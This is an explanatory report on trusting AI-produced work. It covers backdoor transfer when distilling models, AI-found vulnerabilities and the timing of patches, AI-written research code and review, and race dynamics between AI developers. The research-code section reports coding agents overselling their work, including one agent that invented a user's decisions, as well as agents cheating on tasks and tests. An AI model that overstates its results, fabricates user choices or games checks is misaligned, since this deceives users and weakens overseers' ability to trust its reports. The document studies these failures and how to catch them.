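Filtering the training data is not enough to protect a company that distils a stronger model. The risk is greatest when the teacher and student come from the same original model, such as when an open-weight model is fine-tuned on the outputs of another version of that model. Using a student from a different family, or training on text without the teacher's probabilities, is safer, but neither rules out transfer.

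The company can also train a second student on similar data from a different teacher and compare the two students. This can reveal unexpected differences, but only on questions someone thinks to ask. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that the student of a deliberately corrupted teacher is likely to inherit its harmful traits. The replications mostly tested harmless preferences, so there is much less evidence on how readily harmful ones are passed on.

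Distillation should remove a backdoor like the signature one, though. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the clean one disagree. A company that chooses its own questions will therefore almost certainly get the same answers from either model, and a student model trained on those answers cannot learn the backdoor. The company must write the questions itself, because a dataset supplied by the producer could include triggers.

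## Installing security fixes under time pressure

A company that distrusts an AI model can spend weeks investigating it, but it often has less time to check a security fix because attackers may already be using the flaw. This problem became more common in 2026, as AI systems found flaws faster than people could review and repair them. AI also wrote some of the fixes.

### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of fixes

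Anthropic uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviews by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Vulnerabilities those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
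| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Vulnerabilities that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported. That figure somewhat understates their progress. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so they may include false alarms, and it can miss fixes that maintainers release quietly. Still, reports arrived faster than fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

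In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had fixes and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't changed the details, but they can't judge how serious most of the flaws are until the details come out.

Other projects show a similar backlog. In a programme backed by OpenAI, Trail of Bits counts 2,036 reports of possible bugs in 70 codebases. It has confirmed 1,357 of them, and maintainers have accepted 466 fixes. That is a better rate than Anthropic's, perhaps because engineers in this programme help to write the fixes, a process OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes. Individuals also send in reports from their own AI agents. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the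 Open Source Security Foundation's chief technology officer says that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. Filtering the reports before sending them helps. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

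Neither Anthropic's totals nor Trail of Bits' separate AI-written fixes from human-written ones. The clearest count is for companies repairing their own code, which Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 helped them do for more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those companies didn't have to wait for volunteers to accept the changes.

### How good the AI-written fixes are

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on fixing 213 vulnerabilities across 32 software projects, each with an input that made the program crash. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97% of cases. But only 82% of its fixes also blocked other inputs that exploited the same flaw, and 71% left the program's normal behaviour intact. It passed both checks 59% of the time.

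The agents often patched the code that crashed instead of fixing the mistake that caused the crash. In one example, part of a Ruby interpreter packed a function's arguments wrongly, and another part crashed when reading them. The agent added a check where the crash happened, but a similar operation elsewhere could still crash the same way.

Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay away from the crash, and newer models have since been released, so 59% is probably too low for ordinary fixes today. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a separate study of six complex vulnerabilities by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, also found a low success rate. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, gives that rate as 26% for fixes that required substantial changes in several places. He also reports a rebuttal from Trail of Bits, which found that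 some of the prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test. Trail of Bits counted 86% of the patches as blocking the supplied exploit, though it agrees that this is not a full repair.

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex fix often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, having AI write the fixes will not save overworked maintainers much time on the hardest flaws, and they may be tempted to review less carefully.

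An incomplete fix leaves whoever installs it about as vulnerable as before, but with a false sense of safety, while a fix that breaks normal behaviour can take down a working system.

### The price of waiting

A recipient can wait to see whether other users have trouble with a fix, but attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most of the world's websites use. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade and could let an attacker take over a web server. PHP's maintainers warned users on 20 October and released fixes the next day.

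Releasing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that most attackers can build a working exploit in under an hour with AI. Security companies saw attempts that same day, although one of them, watchTowr, said none had yet succeeded.

For a simple calculation, suppose an attack and a faulty fix would each do the same amount of damage. The risk of an attack is 1% for each day without the fix. A new fix has an 8% chance of being faulty, which halves every two days as other users find and report problems. For someone who waits t days, the total risk is roughly

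0.01t + 0.08 × 0.5^(t/2).

| Delay | Risk of attack | Risk of a faulty fix | Total | Total if attack risk is 4% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 day | 1% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 3 days | 3% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| 7 days | 7% | 0.7% | 7.7% | 28.7% |

When the risk of attack is 1% a day, the best delay before installing a fix is about three days. Waiting through the first day adds 1 percentage point of attack risk and removes 2.3 points of risk from a faulty fix. Waiting through the fourth day removes only about 0.8 points, which is less than it adds. The best delay falls to zero once the attack risk reaches about 2.8% a day. At 4% a day, for example, waiting through even the first day adds more risk than it removes.

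The best delay also depends on whether a faulty fix or an attack would do more damage. If a faulty fix would do ten times as much damage, as it might on a hospital device, the best delay at 1% a day rises to about nine and a half days. According to *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), UK health service guidance recognises that patching medical devices can take three months. Such a delay can also be dangerous. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) gives the example of WannaCry, malware that exploited a vulnerability months after a patch became available.

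Bundling fixes makes the decision harder. Suppose an urgent fix comes in a package with four others for flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, and each of the five fixes has an 8% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one is faulty is 34%, and the best delay for the package grows to about a week. The recipient would do better to install the urgent fix alone, if the producer offers it separately.

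A recipient can also switch the system off. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators to take unpatched PHP systems offline, and that several governments and companies, including Nintendo, did so. This replaces the risk of attack with the cost of downtime. If each day offline costs 1% of what an attack would, then by the earlier calculation the best plan is to stay offline for about three days and then install the fix. That may suit an old marketing site, but few online shops could afford it.

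### What has changed since 2002

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied the same trade-off and used data on real patches to estimate the best time to install one. According to LWN's *When should one apply security patches?*, they looked for the time when the expected loss from a bad patch equals the expected loss from an attack.

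In the example above, the curves cross after 2.9 days, almost exactly when the total risk is lowest. But waiting until the curves cross doesn't work when attacks come quickly. If the risk of attack grows by 4% a day, they cross after about 1.3 days, by which time the total risk has risen from 8% to about 10%. Someone facing fast attacks should therefore compare the total risk at each delay, including no delay.

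Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the study, later summarised its data on a mailing list, saying that producers replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. Suppose that every replaced patch was faulty and that the chance of an undiscovered fault halves every ten days. If the attack risk is 0.2% a day, the best delay before installing is about 25 days. At 1% a day it is two days, and above about 1.2% it is zero.

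The main change since 2002 is that attackers move faster. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a figure of 28.3% for vulnerabilities exploited within 24 hours of disclosure. That looks too high for all published vulnerabilities and probably covers only those that are ever exploited. Even so, many attacks now begin before people who wait several weeks to install a fix can learn much about it. Faults in fixes may also come to light sooner, because automatic updates reach millions of machines within hours, and this would also shorten the best delay before installing.

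Anthropic advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also recommends faster installation but warns that careless rollouts cause downtime. It suggests working out which checks are critical and which exist only out of bureaucratic habit.

### The November 2026 outages

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of updates. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, describe the main ones:

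- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world.
- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, an internal update disrupted Apple's online services, and an internal NSA network for classified information went offline.

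The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from AI. In a separate incident, attackers did break into an unclassified CIA system.

The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI-found flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems at the NSA to "not come back up". The agency said only that the network went offline during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, a fix for a flaw that AI helped to find took down a network at the agency that had urged others to act quickly. The outage alone doesn't show that the NSA was wrong to install the fix. But outsiders can't easily reach an internal network, so it would normally be better to test a fix for a few days before installing it there, unless the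 agency knew of a particular threat.

### Staged rollout and its limits

Operators can use a staged rollout to learn whether a fix causes problems without relying on other people's experience. They install it on a few machines first, watch for trouble, and then install it on the rest.

The best-known case for rolling out updates in stages comes from the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024, it sent new rules for detecting attacks to Windows customers around the world all at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had done most of the damage. Because the update crashed machines almost immediately, a trial on even a small share of them would have exposed the fault.

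Staging helps most when attacks are too fast for a long delay. Suppose the attack risk is 4% a day and an operator has 1,000 machines. Installing the fix on all of them at once carries the full 8% risk of a fault. Suppose the operator instead tries it on 50 machines for six hours, which is long enough to reveal three-quarters of faults. The expected share of machines harmed then falls to about 3.3%:

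- 0.4 points from faults on the first 50 machines
- 1.9 points from faults that the trial misses
- 0.95 points from attacks on the other machines during the six hours.

If the trial reveals a fault, the machines stay exposed until a better fix arrives. A two-day wait adds about half a point. The calculation also assumes that an attacker who gets into one machine can't spread to the others.

The trial only catches faults that show up early and often. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000 each day, a six-hour trial on 50 machines has about a 1 in 800 chance of revealing it. A fault triggered by a particular date or event may not appear at all. Microsoft traced its November outage partly to what it called a "latent defect" in a network fix it began installing over the summer. A trial of a few days that summer would probably have found nothing wrong. A hostile producer can also build in a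 delay, so staging doesn't replace checking where an update came from.

Automatic rollback limits the damage from faults that show up. The machine keeps a copy of the old version and restores it if the new one fails to start or report that it is working within a set time. The rollback mechanism has to be somewhere the update can't break it. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

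Rolling back a security fix brings back the vulnerability, at a time when attackers may know about it. It can't recover data the faulty version has sent out, and it may not recover data that version has damaged. It also works only if something detects the fault. A program that runs but calculates the wrong wages will pass a check that only tests whether it has started.

### If everyone waits

The chance of a faulty fix falls over time only because some people install it and report problems. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* describes how administrators benefit from other users' complaints and workarounds. If everyone waited three days, nobody would learn from others in that time. Each would face a 3% risk from attacks plus the original 8% risk from the fix, or 11% in total, which is worse than installing it immediately.

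Each operator nevertheless does best by installing the fix a little later than the rest. In practice, differences between operators partly solve this problem. An operator whose public website faces a 4% daily risk should install the fix at once, and operators with less exposed systems can then learn from the result. Companies under pressure from rivals may also install early. But this early experience is useful only if the first machines resemble the later ones and their owners report what goes wrong.

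The producer can avoid the standoff by choosing who gets the fix first, such as by sending it to a random 1% of machines. A random sample is more likely to include unusual set-ups than a group of volunteers, and nobody gains by holding back. The owners of those first machines still take on extra risk for everyone else, so the producer has good reason to leave out hospitals and to help quickly if something breaks.

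## AI developers using research code written by their own models

AI companies now use their current models to write much of the code that trains and tests the next ones, so each version helps to build its successor, as with Thompson's compiler. A fault in this code can harm far more people than a fault in a payroll program, which mostly harms the people on the payroll. If the fault is in the code that tests a new model for dangerous behaviour, it can lead a company to release that model to millions of people and then use it to write the next round of code.

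### How much the models write, and who reviews it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, still infers that coding agents more than double what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

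AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because it comes from individual engineers describing their own work (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also Claude, reads proposed changes before they can merge. People concentrate on the riskier ones, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team that makes Claude Code keeps a complete mental model of the code, and that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

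Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that the automated review catches "pretty much every bug" (Fortune, 2026). But when Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had already got past human engineers, so they were probably harder to spot than most. Still, a company that relies on an AI reviewer to catch what people miss should expect many such bugs to get through.

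Review before merging also covers only code that somebody wants to merge. Researchers write many short scripts that run one experiment and draw one graph, and the results can influence a decision even if the script never enters the shared codebase.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and other software companies have the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45% of them, and 47% said their organisations had AI agents review code that those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the result.

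### From reading code to improving specifications

In October 2025 Cherny told NPR that "Every line of code should be reviewed", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. By July 2026 he was describing a way of working in which people read much less of it. A thread he posted that month set out five steps, which the blog post rentierdigital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?* summarises roughly as follows:

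- **Step 0:** AI does no work that matters.
- **Step 1:** One person works with one agent and makes every decision.
- **Step 2:** One person runs five to ten agents at once, each on its own copy of the code.
- **Step 3:** Agents review each other's work and routine changes merge automatically, while people deal with the exceptions.
- **Step 4:** One person directs a thousand or more agents by setting goals, and judges the outcomes instead of reading the changes.

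Cherny wrote that Anthropic was at step 3 and moving towards step 4, which he had just reached himself. At step 3, he wrote, people stop asking whether someone read the code and instead ask "what context was the model missing".

For example, suppose an agent tests a model on questions that were also in its training data, which makes the model look better than it is. At step 1, someone who reads the code might notice the mistake and correct that one experiment. At step 3, they would add a rule to the agents' instructions and an automatic check that compares the test questions with the training data. This prevents the same mistake in every later experiment, including ones nobody reads. But someone has to discover the mistake first, which becomes less likely as people read less code.

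Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* describes a similar process built around documents. An accepted statement of intent starts the design work, and an approved specification starts the planning. If a measurement of the running software later goes outside its limits, a new statement of intent is produced and restarts the cycle. The process can correct any error that shows up in those measurements. Cherny also advises teams to use automated review and sandboxes at every step, and to establish that they can trust the process before automating more.

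### How often agents overstate their work

The research organisation Transluce measured how often agents make their work look better to users than it is, which it calls overselling. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, its Docent team collected 8,600 real coding sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from the public dataset SWE-chat.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session by listing what the agent had told the user, then searching the session record for evidence. A claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it had never checked. When Opus 5 rated a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol defended the agent as strongly as it could, then decided whether the rating should stand. The researchers checked samples by hand and revised the instructions.

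The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one severe case, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented the user's decisions, saved them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them as the user's own. In a much milder case, an agent listed a link on a web page as "verified working" although it could not log in to see the page.

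The 34.7% includes many cases like the second one, as well as cases where the agent later corrected its false claim. But the judge had trouble detecting things the agent left out. The gap between 34.7% and 5.7% is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models for different tasks.

Even low rates add up over a long project. If 5.7% of sessions involve overselling, a project of 100 sessions will have about six such sessions. If 1.8% of sessions involve severe overselling and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one severe case in 100 sessions is 84%.

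METR found a related problem in its tests of how long a task AI agents can complete. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, it reviewed runs that had counted as successes and found that agents had cheated in at least 16% of those on tasks longer than eight hours. This share is an estimate of the chance that work is bad after it has passed the check. By the expected-value rule, a recipient who faces a 16% chance of bad work should use it only if the loss from bad work is less than about five times the benefit from good work. Cheating was much less common on easier tasks, so the figure does not apply to everyday coding.

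In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes the same pattern in his own use of AI agents. He found agents overselling their work most troublesome on difficult tasks that no program could easily check, though he acknowledges that his tasks are unusual. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that cheating can mislead users where success is hard to verify. Its staff read the records of all the capability tests it publishes to check that cheating has not inflated the results, which takes the kind of human attention that companies are trying to save.

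### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks, whose answers are easy to verify, from fuzzy tasks, whose answers are not. A competition programming problem with an automatic checker is a crisp task. Leike argues that fuzzy tasks are harder to automate, and that alignment research is difficult to automate because it involves them.

In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while passing the same correctness checks. Anyone can confirm the speedup by timing the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

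A safety experiment can look just as crisp and still contain fuzzy parts. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

(accuracy achieved − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's best accuracy − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model can reach 80%, a method that gets 65% has closed a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

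Suppose a mistake in the code let the strong model see the correct answers to some test questions, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. The score would jump from 25% to 95%, although the method was no better. The code would still run without errors and pass every test of whether it handled data in the right format. Nothing suggests that this happened in Anthropic's experiment, where people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to the company's full-size models, so a high score in the small experiment did not show that the method would work in practice.

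Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment as an example of a crisp task, but they acknowledge that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. For example, deciding which questions to leave out of a test, or what to do with answers the scoring program cannot read, can change the conclusion without causing the code to fail.

In most fields, they argue, later experiments or real use expose the errors that reviewers miss. In safety research, this may happen too late. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake, and the first clear evidence of it could be a catastrophe.

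The argument applies best to behaviour that is rare, delayed or deliberately hidden. Users will soon supply plenty of evidence if a chatbot often gives bad medical advice, but months of ordinary use would reveal little about a model that would misbehave only once it had access to something valuable. Researchers also tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them and to accept results they hoped for, so repeated experiments may correct pessimistic errors more reliably than optimistic ones.

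### Are the checks improving fast enough?

Supporters of more automation reply that agents and checks are both getting better. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, compared with 45% for earlier Opus models. The automated reviewer finds some bugs that expert engineers missed, and a company can run it on every change.

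This is good evidence of progress on ordinary code but weaker evidence about research conclusions, partly because of how Anthropic measures success. Another copy of Claude counts a session as successful if the agent clearly completed the task without the user having to correct it. A user who doesn't notice an error won't correct it, so a session in which the agent overstated its results can count as a success. Cheating also has not fallen everywhere. METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. And people give better models harder tasks, on which cheating is more common.

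Repeated checking and correction removes the errors that the checks detect, so the errors that remain are increasingly ones the checks miss. This happens, for example, when a program is revised until it passes a fixed set of tests. A company can find out how serious the problem is by planting known faults in experimental code and counting how many the checks miss. It can also have people read the small part of the code that determines the result, such as the scoring and the separation of training data from test data, and leave agents to write the rest. This would not catch every error, but it takes much less time than reading all the code.

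### Why caution is penalised

Reviewing code takes time, so a company that reviews more may lose to a rival that reviews less. A simple game shows how this can lead two companies to a result neither wants.

Two firms compete for a prize of 100. If both review their AI-written code, or if neither does, they split the prize. If only one skips review, it finishes sooner and wins the whole prize. Each firm that skips review adds an independent 10% chance of an accident that costs both firms 200.

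If both firms review, each gets 50. If only one skips review, it gets 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 80, while the other wins nothing and has an expected loss of 20. If both skip, the chance of an accident is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so each gets 50 − 0.19 × 200, or 12.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | 50 | −20 |
| **Firm skips** | 80 | 12 |

Each firm does better by skipping whatever its rival does, since 80 is more than 50 and 12 is more than −20. Both therefore skip and end up with 12 each, when they could have had 50 each. Neither has misjudged the risk, so better information about the danger would not be enough to change the outcome.

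### A race with more than two choices

Real companies choose how careful to be as well as whether to review. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its s is the chance that its AI is safe. Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

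Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − d, so overtaking is worth at most s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore hold back as long as

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ d/e.

The leading team chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in front. That level is d/e, capped at 1, where d is the team's lead and e is how much the teams mind losing. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing half as much, safety would double to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

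Extra competitors make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the next is 1/3 with two teams but only 1/6 with five. Teams may also choose less safety when they know more about each other. With two teams and e at 1, teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of 0.5. When they know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to 1/3, because close rivals can see that a small cut in safety would put them ahead.

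The model assumes that one team wins everything and that safety work only slows a team down. AI companies have so far shared a growing market, and the lead has passed between them, so the model fits best if one advance could give its owner a lasting advantage. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously, saying that the incentive to quietly break a pause in AI development would be "enormous" because whoever continued could inherit the lead.

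Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking code to fall more slowly than the cost of writing it. If they are right, developers will be more tempted to skip review. An engineer who spends 10% of the working day reviewing code would need 80% of it to review eight times as much at the same pace. AI reviewers can do some of that reading.

### What could change the incentives

Skipping review may save less time in practice than it does in the game. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause in about two hours, but the company estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. New features also kept breaking old ones in Carlini's compiler project. If delays from bugs like these leave the only firm that skips review with less than a 68% chance of winning, reviewing is the better choice in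 the game whatever the rival does.

This gives companies a good commercial reason to check code whose faults crash a training run or make a model visibly worse, but much less reason to check whether a safety test is too easy to pass. Such a test makes a model look ready sooner, so finding the fault causes a delay.

Customers could make up the difference by paying for assurance. In the game, review becomes the better choice in both columns if every firm that reviews its code gets a bonus of more than 32, whether or not it wins the prize. Banks and hospitals might well pay more for a model with a documented safety process. But they can't see a company's research code, so they would need an independent inspector. They would also be paying mostly for protection against harm to themselves, while people who aren't customers could still bear much of the damage from an accident.

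Liability can also cover harm to outsiders. Suppose an accident also does 300 of damage to them, and the firm that causes it must compensate everyone. Reviewing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival reviews, a firm that skips review expects 100 − 0.1 × 700 = 30, less than the 50 it would get by reviewing. If the rival skips, reviewing leaves the firm with 0, because the rival pays for any accident, while skipping leaves it with −16.5 if the firms share the outsiders' damage when both cause accidents.

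Making a firm pay only for its rival's damage would not be enough, since being the only one to skip the review would still bring in 60. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. If the firm goes bankrupt after losing 300, it expects 100 − 0.1 × 300, or 70, from skipping, so it again chooses to skip. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with more money would have a reason to inspect the firm's work before an accident. For a catastrophe that no insurer could cover, a government would have to require the review in advance.

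A shared standard with a penalty for breaking it works like the customers' bonus. The expected penalty has to exceed 32, so if inspectors catch only one violation in five, the fine has to be more than 160. Firms that compete repeatedly might also keep to a standard without fines. A firm that alone skips review gains 30 once, but it loses 38 in every later round if its rival then stops reviewing for good. Keeping to the standard is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 44%. This works only if each firm notices when the other skips and neither expects the current round to decide the race.

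Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way everyone could verify. It also points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Careless review would be even harder to detect from outside, because a company can produce a record of approvals without anyone having understood the code. An inspector with access to the company's systems could learn more by choosing a few important safety results at random, asking for the code behind them, and having someone else rerun the experiments.
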